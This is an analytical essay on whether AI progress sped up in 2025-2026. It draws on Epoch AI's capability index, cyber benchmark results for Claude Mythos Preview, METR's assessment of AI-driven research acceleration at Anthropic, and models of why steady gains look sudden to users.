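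Checking this means comparing how fast costs and time horizons grow. Ord reasons that if both triple each year, AI's cost relative to a person's stays the same, and if costs grow faster than time horizons, the best systems become less competitive. He thinks the cost of peak performance has plausibly been growing exponentially.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* replies that his analysis includes only models that were the best when they came out. Once a model reaches a given level of ability, the price of reaching that level falls quickly, partly because companies train smaller models on the reasoning of larger ones. This weakens the claim that high costs are permanent, but the records themselves may still have come only from higher spending. The public data aren't enough to determine how much later generations improved at a fixed budget.

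### A jump, a slope change or both

The evidence for a slope change is the stronger of the two. The faster pace appears on three of Epoch AI's four measures, and a line fitted to scores up to late 2025 predicted the June 2026 record to within half a point. The reasoning records since September 2024 have risen in a nearly straight line, at 14 points a year. So far, they show neither the levelling off that Ord's argument implies nor a further acceleration across the industry.

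There was probably also a jump, but it was smaller and is harder to confirm. In the two-line fits, it is roughly 5 points, or less than a year of progress at the older rate. At the time, the first reasoning models didn't clearly break the trend. Epoch AI's line for non-reasoning models gives 132.6 on their release date, with a 90% range of about 127 to 138, and o1-mini scored 136.6. The full version of o1 scored 142.7 that December, when the top of the range was about 139. A smooth acceleration that began in spring 2024 would fit most of these scores without a jump.

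Reasoning models were a major part of a change that probably began earlier, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and perhaps other models. The evidence is strongest for programming, mathematics and other work that a program can check.

Claude Fable 5 was 5.6 points above a single trend line for the whole period, or about six months early, but it was on schedule relative to the line since 2024. A claim that a 2026 model broke the trend, or that Anthropic has sped up since October 2025, therefore has to use the faster trend since 2024 as its baseline.

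## Whether Claude Mythos Preview and later models broke the trend

Anthropic published its first trend analysis of Claude Mythos Preview in the model's system card on 7 April 2026, and a second nine days later in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7. Both use the AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's ECI, and the two indexes are on different scales. In the second analysis, Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the trend line through Anthropic's earlier record-setting models. At that line's slope of 13.6 points a year, the model was about five months early. Opus 4.7 was 1.0 point above the line, which made it less than a month early and was within the margin of error.

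### A larger model or a faster pace

Mythos Preview is the first model in a new tier that Anthropic places above Opus, and a larger model should score above a line fitted to smaller ones. Suppose a score depends on both the release date and the model's size:

score = *a* + *b t* + *c* ln *N*,

where *t* is the date in years, *N* is the size, and *a*, *b* and *c* are constants. If size stays the same, the scores rise along a line with slope *b*. A model twice as large scores *c* ln 2 points above that line, and so does every later model of the larger size. The record then jumps once, when the company moves up a size, and continues at the old pace. Opus 4.7, an Opus-sized model, would stay on the lower line, as it did.

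A modest increase in size would account for the whole five-month lead. On the figures used earlier to compare GPT-4 with GPT-5, effective compute grows about ninefold a year, or about 2.5-fold in five months, so Anthropic would have needed about 2.5 times the effective compute its own trend implied. The slope of 13.6 already includes the usual growth of Anthropic's models, so size explains the jump only if it grew faster than usual. Outsiders have no reliable compute figure for Mythos Preview.

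Opus 4.7's ordinary score is only weak evidence that the pace hadn't changed. If Mythos Preview was speeding up Anthropic's researchers, the benefit would show up in models they developed with its help, and Opus 4.7 must have been nearly finished by the time they had it.

Anthropic's first analysis estimated the new pace at 28.8 points a year if the trend line bent at Claude Opus 4.5 and 67.4 if it bent at Opus 4.6. Seven months later, METR drew a trend through Anthropic's newer models, and dprkay gives its slope as 29 points a year, which supports the lower estimate. The jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview did not start a period of progress at four times the old rate, but the scores are still consistent with progress at about twice the old rate.

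### Two verdicts on hacking

Anthropic claimed a leap in finding software weaknesses and in turning known weaknesses into working attacks. One outside analysis of Mythos Preview's hacking skill estimated its lead at seven months, and another estimated it at about three weeks.

The larger figure comes from Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It combines about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which test exploitation, into the Cyber-ECI and fits a straight line to scores since early 2025. Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the line (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

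The smaller figure comes from Point Estimate's *How good is Mythos?*, a May 2026 newsletter post. The post fits a separate trend in log-odds to the record scores on each benchmark, resamples the data many times, and takes the median lead across benchmarks each time. This put Mythos Preview 0.75 months ahead of trend, or 2.6 months at the 90th percentile. GPT-5.5 was 1.36 months ahead, or 4.8 months at the 90th percentile.

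The two analyses partly measured different models. Some testers had an early checkpoint, saved before training was complete. Epoch AI found this version very close to GPT-5.5 in hacking skill. The companies in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for securing important software, received a much stronger version on 7 April.

Results from the UK's AI Security Institute show the difference. One of its tests, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 did so in two, while Opus 4.6 reached step 28 in its best attempt. When Point Estimate was written, no model had completed Cooling Tower, the institute's harder network. The April version later completed it in three of ten attempts, and no other model had yet done so. The Microsoft result that Point Estimate used, which was almost exactly on trend,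 also came from the early version.

Point Estimate and Epoch AI also disagree about CyberGym, a benchmark in which models try to crash programs using descriptions of past weaknesses. Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%. Point Estimate considers this the strongest evidence against a large jump, because CyberGym has enough earlier scores for a decent trend line. Epoch AI thinks the benchmark is essentially saturated. It found that about 5% of the tasks can't be solved because their descriptions are too vague, and it suspects that unclear instructions lower the highest achievable score further. The gap between the two models is 0.09 in log-odds if the highest achievable score is 100%, but it would be 0.54, six times as large, if that score were 85%.

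Taking the median across benchmarks adds to the disagreement. If a model's leads on five tests are 0, 0, 1, 8 and 9 months, the median is one month, even if the first three tests are saturated and can't show a longer lead. Much of Mythos Preview's gain on the Cyber-ECI comes from four sources that were not yet saturated: the institute's simulated networks, Anthropic's test on smart contracts (programs that hold cryptocurrency), and two new benchmarks, ExploitBench and ExploitGym. ExploitGym gives models 898 real weaknesses, but its creators estimate that only 60% to 70% of them permit the required attack. Epoch AI therefore set the benchmark's ceiling at 65%, and found that its results hardly changed for any ceiling of 50% or more.

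The Cyber-ECI is the better guide because it uses the version that companies received and benchmarks that can distinguish between strong models. Its seven-month estimate is still uncertain, because an index of this kind probably overestimates the difficulty of new benchmarks and therefore the ability of the first model to do well on them. A lead of at least three months in exploitation is well supported.

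### Why the number of flaws found is a poor measure

No unsaturated benchmark measures how well models find weaknesses in source code, so Epoch AI looked at the public records of 21 notable organisations. The number of weaknesses rated high or critical was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Discoveries take time to enter the public record, so the count will probably rise further.

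The count also depends on how hard people look. Suppose a company finds one flaw for every $1,000 it spends searching. If it raises its budget from $100,000 to $350,000, it finds 250% more flaws with the same model. In practice, returns would diminish as the easy flaws ran out, but a large rise in spending can still produce a spike in the count. Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for Anthropic's models, and OpenAI was funding a similar effort.

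Other evidence suggests that earlier models were already good at finding security weaknesses. AISLE, a security start-up, claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the weaknesses Anthropic credited to Mythos Preview. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had reportedly checked their code with several AI tools before they got access to Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview found one low-severity weakness and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was more advanced at finding problems than the earlier tools.

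Some users did report a clear improvement. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers, and the security company Palo Alto Networks reported that frontier models did a year's worth of testing in under three weeks. Epoch AI thinks the main advantage is fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws are serious, because a model that can build an exploit can check that a flaw is real. Measuring a jump in the ability to find flaws would require giving an older model and Mythos Preview the same code and budget.

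### General ability on the public index

Point Estimate notes that Anthropic's chart includes only its own models, so it can't show whether the industry's record rose faster than before. Mythos Preview had no official ECI score at the time, so the post estimates one using Epoch AI's published code and the benchmark results in Anthropic's system card. The estimate is 160.4, about one month ahead of the industry trend, with a range from one month behind to 3.7 months ahead. Replacing SWE-bench Verified with the harder SWE-bench Pro and adding a few other tests raises the estimate to 161.5, or two months ahead.

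The swap is sensible because SWE-bench Verified gives an implausible result for this model. OpenAI had found material flaws in at least 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, which suggests that a model solving problems fairly could score at most about 84%. Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, so it must have passed at least 51 of the flawed problems. That score was also ten months ahead of the benchmark's trend, because record scores had barely moved for almost a year. Anthropic concluded that memorisation was not the main reason for the gains, but Point Estimate doubts this for SWE-bench Verified. On SWE-bench Pro, the model was about three months ahead of the trend.

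| Measure | Models in the baseline | Lead of Mythos Preview | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| AECI | Anthropic's | 5 months | Not given |
| ECI, Point Estimate's two estimates | All companies' | 1 to 2 months | 1 month behind to 4.5 months ahead |
| Cyber-ECI | All companies' | 7 months | 3 to 13 months |
| Hacking benchmarks, pooled by Point Estimate | All companies' | 0.75 months | 2.6 months at the 90th percentile |

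Mythos Preview's lead in general ability is small enough to depend on which release date is used. Point Estimate dated Mythos Preview by its announcement and every other model by the day the public could use it. Dating Mythos Preview a month later would shorten its lead by a month. The public got a comparable model on 9 June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 alongside Mythos 5, and Fable 5 was on the post-2024 trend.

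GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, continued the same trend. Epoch AI gives it a score of 167, and the post-2024 trend line extended to that date gives 166.5. The record rose 17 points in the 13 months after GPT-5, or about 16 points a year. Astra's results on particular tests, such as ARC-AGI-3, looked far more dramatic. The public index shows no second bend in 2026, which agrees with what Kinniment and colleagues found for public models on checkable tasks.

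### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence of a change of pace in 2026 comes from inside Anthropic. From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff examined the company's internal data to judge how much AI was accelerating its research. According to the summary that thezvi reproduces, they saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training compute and how efficiently the company's methods used it, staff surveys, and spending on AI agents. They also held about 15 interviews with key staff.

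METR's assessment contains two estimates of the acceleration. One is that AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). The other is its staff's overall judgement that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic seemed to have made as much benchmark progress in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025.

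METR had data on three unreleased Anthropic models, according to The Indian Express. Anthropic labelled them Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4 for METR, and finished training them in July, in August to September, and in September to October. Anthropic had estimated an acceleration of 1.7 times in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's explanation that its own figure is higher because it includes the newer unreleased models.

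The increase from 1.7 to 1.9 is small compared with the interval. The unreleased models matter more because they came after Mythos Preview and improved faster than the old pace of about 15 points a year, which is evidence against a one-time jump with no change in pace. The alternative fit by dprkay, a jump followed by a faster pace, implies about 25 points a year instead of METR's 29, so both fits show the pace increasing.

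These extra models may add less evidence than their number suggests, because two of them may share pretraining with public models. dprkay inferred this from METR's chart, where Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 have the same dates as two public models and differ from them by only 1.6 to 1.7 points.

Their dates could also affect the slope. Suppose the newest model scored 29 points above the best model of a year earlier, but Anthropic would normally have released it two months later. If it were dated by that later release, as the older models are, the gain would have taken 14 months, making the pace 25 points a year and the ratio 1.6. The true effect is probably smaller, because METR's line uses all the models and several of the recent ones are public.

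METR said its estimate could be too high because the AECI mostly measures tasks with checkable answers, on which models may be improving faster than they are at other work. Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look fast by comparison. The estimate could also be too low, because some growth rates had recently risen further and the AECI had sometimes understated growth in models' real-world impact.

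### Whether AI caused the acceleration

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. This makes model size a weaker explanation for the year as a whole, but not necessarily for Mythos Preview, because a company can keep its total compute growing at the old rate and still produce a jump by putting more of that compute into one unusually large model.

METR attributed most of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI. Infobae reports that METR put the share at about 80%, with great uncertainty. METR thought other causes had probably played a large role in late 2025. Staff told METR that AI contributed mainly by helping human researchers and less by working on its own, but METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

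In informal Slack polls, staff who used the company's strongest internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considered this very weak evidence because people answered quickly and because individual productivity differs from the company's overall pace.

Analysts also disagree about how much a gain in staff speed accelerates overall progress. Ryan Greenblatt estimates that a fourfold gain would make progress about 1.75 times as fast. Anthropic calculated that doubling the pace would take about a 40-fold gain. If both relations follow power laws, a 12-fold gain would make progress 2.7 times as fast by Greenblatt's conversion and 1.6 times as fast by Anthropic's. That spread is almost as wide as METR's range for the acceleration, so the survey can't narrow that range.

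Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* makes an earlier objection to the survey answers. Taken literally, a fourfold productivity gain means Anthropic would be just as well off without AI if its staff did everything four times as fast, including thinking and holding meetings. The post describes this as very unlikely for Mythos Preview.

Code volume is a more concrete measure. Anthropic reported in June that its engineers were each merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021 to 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity, not quality. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argued that eight times the code implies that researchers produced more than twice as much, provided that each line is as good as before. In a simple model, research output is the square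 root of code multiplied by other work, so eight times the code with the same amount of other work gives 2.8 times the output. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions, and the estimate would be lower if AI-written code were longer or less useful than human code.

The evidence that AI was the main cause of the acceleration therefore depends heavily on ruling out compute and on internal data that METR could not publish. The explanation is plausible, and METR's researchers had far better information than anyone else outside the company. But the 80% share has less support than the acceleration.

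The share of the increase that comes from AI affects whether Anthropic has crossed its own safety threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, concluded that Anthropic already appeared to have reached "dramatic acceleration", the policy's term for a doubling of the pace. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would be moving at 1.2 times the old rate without AI, so AI would be speeding it up by a factor of 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7. If the pace has tripled, the factor is 3 ÷ 1.4, or about 2.1. Anthropic's pace has probably doubled compared with its historical pace, but its recent policy uses the pace it would have had without AI as the baseline, and the central estimate is slightly short of a doubling by that measure.

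### Anthropic's own estimates and its response

Anthropic's account changed during the year. In its August risk report, the company wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster but probably not twice as fast (Benzinga, 2026). It was less confident of this than before because its most concrete tests were saturating and no longer showed further improvement. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, put the speedup at 1.5 times or more, according to thezvi.

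METR (2026) had criticised an earlier version of the argument in its review of the February risk report, finding that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusions about AI research. METR said that Anthropic's survey had too few participants and coarse answer options, and that the company had overlooked the possibility that research could speed up substantially before AI could do all of it. METR read both the public and private versions of the August report. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's finding that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

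Sam McCandlish, who leads much of Anthropic's safety work, replied on the day of METR's assessment. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, he wrote that he agreed with many of METR's conclusions and that AI was speeding up research, though it was hard to specify by how much. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace in the coming weeks, including where it stood against its safety policy.

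### The sceptics' case

One objection is that Anthropic may only have been catching up, since the record score on the public index has risen at a steady rate since 2024. This fits the public data, but METR's estimate partly depends on models that no outsider could test. If those models were well ahead of public ones, the index would show the change only after Anthropic released them.

Naam raises a different objection, based on the gap he found between benchmarks and real work. He attributes the gap partly to evaluators' reliance on tasks that a program can mark as a success or failure, which favours clear-cut problems over messy ones. Anthropic has not published data like those he used from OpenAI and Google, so his evidence can't rule out that Anthropic's pace has doubled on the well-specified tasks METR was describing. But it is a good reason not to assume that the company's useful output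 has doubled too.

Revenue is a rough check that doesn't depend on benchmarks. Todd calculates that Anthropic's revenue grew at an annualised rate of 81 times in the first three months of 2026. Some of that growth came from customers who would otherwise have paid a competitor. He proposes watching whether Anthropic can keep growing at something like its longer-term rate of tenfold a year once it has most of the market and can gain little more from rivals. Even then, the growth might come from better products or more computing power for serving customers, so revenue is at best supporting evidence that the models are improving faster.

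### What outsiders cannot check

Anthropic could redact non-public information from the assessment, and METR could disclose only that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on the redacted material. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic's cuts included the analysis of possible bottlenecks (limits that could stop the acceleration). METR saw no significant bottlenecks for the next 12 months, but it was not confident in this conclusion, and its view had changed several times as it received more data.

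Outsiders can see the AECI chart and refit its trend line, as dprkay did, but they can't rerun the tests on the unreleased models, examine Anthropic's private benchmarks, or verify that training compute grew at its old rate. METR acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. Much of the unpublished evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have ended the disagreement.

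McCandlish defended the redactions, saying that explaining exactly what was driving the speedup would reveal commercial secrets and help other companies accelerate, which would make the risks worse. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

Newer public models offer a partial test. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 four days after METR published its assessment, and outsiders can compare the public model with the rest of the industry on the ECI. The post-2024 trend gives an expected score of 169.4 for that date. A score several points higher would be the first sign on the public index of the change METR measured inside the company, though further models would be needed to tell a faster pace from another jump. A score near 169 would be compatible with METR's finding if Anthropic had been catching up, or if its strongest models were still unreleased.

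## Why steady progress can look sudden to users

The best score on Epoch AI's index has risen in a nearly straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year on Epoch AI's estimate. Many users remember the same period as a series of leaps. Both accounts can be right, because people start giving a model a task only once doing so saves them time, so their use doesn't rise in proportion to its score. Delegating a task is a yes-or-no decision, so use can jump while the underlying skill improves smoothly, just as scores can on a test that gives no partial credit.

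### When delegating starts to pay

Suppose a task takes a person 60 minutes. Trying the AI and checking its work takes 25 minutes, and if the AI fails, the person has to do the task anyway. If the AI succeeds with probability *p*, the expected time in minutes is

25 + (1 − *p*) × 60.

At a 35% success rate, the expected time is 64 minutes, so the person is better off without the AI. At 50%, it is 55 minutes. The two options take equal time on average when *p* is 25/60, or about 42%. In general, delegating saves time on average when *p* is greater than the time spent trying and checking divided by the time the task takes without the AI.

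In the next table, the AI improves at a constant pace of one unit of log-odds a year.

| Year | Success rate | Expected time with the AI | Time saved by a sensible user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 78 minutes | None |
| 1 | 27% | 69 minutes | None |
| 2 | 50% | 55 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 3 | 73% | 41 minutes | 19 minutes |
| 4 | 88% | 32 minutes | 28 minutes |

During the second year, the user goes from never delegating this task to always delegating it, but the benefit grows continuously from zero once the success rate passes 42%. This fits Christiano's view that the first useful version of a technology is only slightly useful.

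The threshold can also change while the model stays the same. If a better interface cuts the time for trying the AI and checking its work from 25 minutes to 15, the threshold falls to 25%, and an AI that succeeds 35% of the time is suddenly worth using. The threshold rises if failures take up more time. For example, if some mistakes get past the check, so that a failure adds 90 minutes on average instead of 60, the AI has to succeed 61% of the time.

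OpenAI may have passed such a threshold in 2026. Its November report on how its researchers use coding agents, *Research acceleration* (2026), estimates that agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks on their own in March and 46% in October. If trying the agent and checking its work took the same fraction of the task as in the example, a researcher who delegated a three-hour task lost 34 minutes on average in March and saved 8 minutes in October. On four-to-eight-hour tasks, success rose from 13% to 35%, still below the 42% needed to save time.

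That fraction is an assumption, and the real one may be higher. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian article on the same data, reports that agents' working time per researcher rose elevenfold, from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour workdays per day. It also reports that, by OpenAI's own version of the ECI, frontier models had gained only 16.4 points a year since August 2025, close to Epoch AI's 14. A threshold would make use grow much faster than ability, but there are other possible causes. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of the researchers ran at least four agents at once, which multiplies agent time without taking much more of the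 researcher's time. OpenAI also warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they hand over as the models improved.

### When many people switch together

If everyone in a group starts using an AI at a similar success rate, a modest improvement can change what nearly all of them do. Suppose these thresholds follow a bell curve averaging 42%, and a new model raises the success rate from 35% to 50%. If about two-thirds of people have thresholds within 3 points of the average, the share using the AI goes from 1% to over 99%. If two-thirds are within 15 points instead, it goes from 32% to 70%. The same release looks like a sudden change in the first group and ordinary growth in the second.

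Users need different levels of reliability, because some mistakes matter more than others. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports METR's first measurement of that model, from December 2025. Its 50% time horizon was a record 4 hours 49 minutes, but its 80% horizon was 27 minutes, about the same as for older models. A user who could accept failure half the time had a much more capable assistant, but one who needed four successes in five had gained little. For the second user, Marcus is right that 50% is a low bar.

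Success rates also vary by type of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code for running finished models. A company whose tasks differ this much will pass its thresholds one at a time, so its total use should grow fairly smoothly. Use also varies among staff. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day in October, at list prices, while the researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000.

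News has the opposite effect, because it gets people to try a model at the same time even if their thresholds differ. Most people don't retest an AI every month. Someone who gave up on chatbots after a bad experience and came back 18 months later, when a release made headlines, would see about 21 points of progress at once. That is nearly as much as the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

Experienced programmers may have switched to working with AI in large numbers between 2025 and 2026. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) cites a 2025 trial in which coding agents made such programmers 19% less productive. METR, which ran that trial, tried to repeat it, but reported in February that the new data were unreliable (METR, 2026), mainly because many more developers had refused to take part if they might have to work without AI. METR thinks its estimate of the speedup is probably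 too low as a result, since those who refused were likely to be the ones who gained most from AI. It had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which changed who signed up. The refusals show that developers' preferences had changed, but they don't measure how much time AI was saving them.

### What ChatGPT added

Many people date the AI boom from 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. The model behind it was a version of GPT-3.5 adapted for conversation, and its original training had finished early that year. Developers could already pay to use GPT-3.5 models through OpenAI's API, which lets other programs send text to a model, and people who didn't write code could use them on a web page called the Playground. GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as programmers type, had also been available since June 2022. Demirer and colleagues call it the first widely adopted coding assistant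 built on a language model.

GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, was not the strongest model at the time. It scored 70% on the MMLU exam questions, while Google's Flan-PaLM had scored 75% a month before ChatGPT came out, though the public couldn't use it. According to METR measurements reported in the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-3.5 could do software tasks that take a programmer about 30 seconds, and GPT-4, released three and a half months after ChatGPT, could do tasks of about four minutes. Task length therefore doubled three times between the two models, yet most people remember ChatGPT as the shock.

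ChatGPT mainly made it easier to try a model. Because OpenAI had trained it on conversations, people could ask for something in ordinary words and correct it with a follow-up message, instead of learning how to write a good prompt. It was also free, but the API had already been cheap, at about two cents for 750 words. The bigger obstacle had been opening a paid account and working out what to do with it. If that takes an hour and each task given to the model saves five minutes, a newcomer needs 12 tasks to recover the time. With a free chat page that takes a minute to open, the first task is enough.

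The model's skill mattered too, since the same page built on a much weaker model would have disappointed people. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports the losses OpenAI published in November 2026 and the abilities it noticed at each level. GPT-3 could learn a task from a few examples. GPT-3.5, at a loss of about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4, at about 0.91, could usefully reason in writing before answering. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, stressed that it had not been obvious in advance which ability would appear at which loss.

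He gave mathematics as a more recent case. OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved problems for over a year when it upgraded to a model with a loss of about 0.76, which began answering long-standing questions one after another. OpenAI matched these abilities to losses only after they appeared, so the list records past surprises but can't forecast the next one.

For a trend test, ChatGPT was a large jump in public attention and use but at most a small jump in ability. Nobody can say how much of the jump in attention and use came from the conversation training, the interface or the price, because OpenAI introduced all three at once.

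### Looking for a break in 2022

*Coupled-NeuralHP* (Rafe and Das, 2026) tested whether the public response to AI changed abruptly at ChatGPT's release in 2022 or at other events that year. The study combined US data from 2014 to 2023 on monthly publications of AI patents and Google searches for 20 terms such as "machine learning", "deepfake" and "ChatGPT".

For each month of 2022, the study fitted its model to the 12 months before and the 12 months after, first together and then separately, and scored how much the split improved the predictions. Four of the months contained a milestone: the image generators DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion, the White House's AI Bill of Rights, and ChatGPT. The other eight were placebos, which indicate how high a score can be without a milestone.

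Rafe and Das found no robust break at any milestone. DALL-E 2's month ranked second of 12, but ChatGPT's ranked 11th, and February, a placebo month, scored highest. The milestone months averaged −2.09 and the placebo months −2.26, a small difference.

| Month in 2022 | Event | Gain in predicting patents | Gain in predicting searches | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | None | 10.29 | −0.044 | 0.358 |
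| April | DALL-E 2 | 4.51 | −0.023 | 0.130 |
| November | ChatGPT | −99.10 | 0.014 | −3.711 |
| December | None | −127.85 | 0.038 | −3.414 |

The combined score rescales the two gains and adds them. ChatGPT's low rank comes from the patents, which are a poor guide to how the public reacted. Patent offices usually publish an application about 18 months after it is filed, so most patents published in 2023 describe work from before ChatGPT. On searches alone, November ranks fifth and December ranks second, just behind January. OpenAI released ChatGPT on the last day of November, so December was the first month in which most people could have searched for it.

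The placebo months are also contaminated, because every window runs to at least December 2022 and each "after" period therefore includes some of the attention ChatGPT received. Rafe and Das found that the estimated link between patents and searches changed most at ChatGPT's month, but they left this out of the score.

They call the analysis exploratory, and say that ten years of US data give it little statistical power and that searches measure attention, not attitudes. Their check against opinion surveys had only three data points. The study is decent evidence that patents and searches together did not change course at ChatGPT's release. It provides very little evidence about whether people started using AI abruptly, because neither series measures use.

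### A break made by a survey question

A change in measurement can create a jump when nobody's behaviour has changed. The share of US firms that told the Census Bureau they used AI went from about 10% to about 18% in November 2025, when the bureau broadened its question from AI used in producing goods or services to AI used in any business function. A bakery whose owner writes job adverts with a chatbot could answer no to the old question and yes to the new one.

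If the share had been rising by 3 points a year, an analyst who joined the two series would see an 8-point jump on the date the wording changed, equal to more than two and a half years of growth. The safest approach is to treat the figures as two separate trends and compare only their slopes. If the bureau had asked the same firms both questions for a few months, an analyst could also estimate how much of the jump came from the wording. Multiplying the old figures by 1.8 is cruder, and it fails if the uses that only the new question counted were growing faster than the rest.

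### Benchmarks ahead of real work

The opposite also happens, when benchmarks improve quickly and users notice much less. The strongest evidence for this is Naam's comparison of benchmark horizons with real work at OpenAI and Google, which found gaps of 33 and 41 times.

At 80% success, those ratios imply benchmark horizons of about nine hours and six hours, compared with 16 minutes and nine minutes of real work. He had already raised OpenAI's figure to allow for errors in the agents' tools and for researchers who gave agents ambiguous or impossible tasks. The forecast in *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario from the AI Futures Project, was too high by a factor of more than 100. The AI Futures Project had warned that benchmark times and real times might differ a lot, and it has since revised its forecasts.

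A 33-fold gap between benchmarks and real work is about five doublings. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report that METR's horizons double about every 3.6 months. At that pace, real work would be about a year and a half behind the benchmarks. If the gap stayed the same size, users would see the same exponential growth, but later. Naam makes the more serious claim that the gap is widening.

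OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check, because two task lengths are enough to fit METR's time-horizon formula, using 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the midpoints of the two ranges.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

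The 50% horizon grew 2.6 times in seven months, doubling every five months, which is close to METR's pace. The 80% horizon grew by less than a third. The 80% figures are shaky because they extend a line through two points to tasks about ten times shorter, but they agree with Naam's. On these numbers, agents became much better at long tasks, which they still often fail, and only slightly more dependable on short ones. A researcher willing to delegate tasks at a 42% success rate would therefore have noticed a much larger change than one who needs 80%, who would have noticed almost none.

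The main argument against Naam's reading is that a company's tasks are not a fixed test. If researchers gave the agents harder work as the agents improved, the success rate at a given task length would rise more slowly than ability did. Naam adjusts for faulty tasks but not for this shift, which could explain some of the slow growth, though we can't tell how much from OpenAI's averages.

METR accepts that there is a gap, and Naam credits METR with trying to close it, most recently with the open-ended tasks in its November update. Computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed those tasks and was not surprised that models did badly on them, according to Newsroom America.

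### More code, few more releases

Even when AI clearly speeds up one step of a job, the finished product may hardly change. Demirer and colleagues measured this using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. Comparing developers within the same year could have misled them, because many apparent non-users were probably using AI privately.

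A study of three generations of coding tools found that commits (saved bundles of changes) rose by 40% with autocomplete, by 140% once developers added agents that work alongside them, and by 180% with agents that work alone. The gains shrank at each later stage of production.

| Output per developer | Multiple after adopting all three kinds of tool |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
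| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with weak links. People still have to review code and decide what to ship, and extra code is a poor substitute for that work. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where zero would mean that AI output can't replace human effort at all. With equal weights for the two, output at one stage would be

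*Y* = ((*X*⁻³ + *H*⁻³) / 2)^(−1/3),

where *X* is the amount of code and *H* is human effort, both starting at 1. Doubling the code raises output by 21%. Multiplying it by ten raises output by 26%, and no amount of further code adds more than a fraction of a point.

People who use software saw even less of a change. The number of new apps has grown since mid-2025, sharply on Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, mildly on Google Play and hardly at all on SourceForge. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise on any of the four. Either the extra apps are poor or people haven't found them yet, and the data don't show which. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use, where gains might be larger.

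Under the same formula, output could still jump suddenly. After a 17-fold increase in code, output is only 1.26 times its starting level. If AI then got good enough at reviewing to double the effective human effort, output would double to 2.5 times its starting level. Someone counting releases would see years of little change followed by a jump, and might credit the jump to whichever model came out that month.
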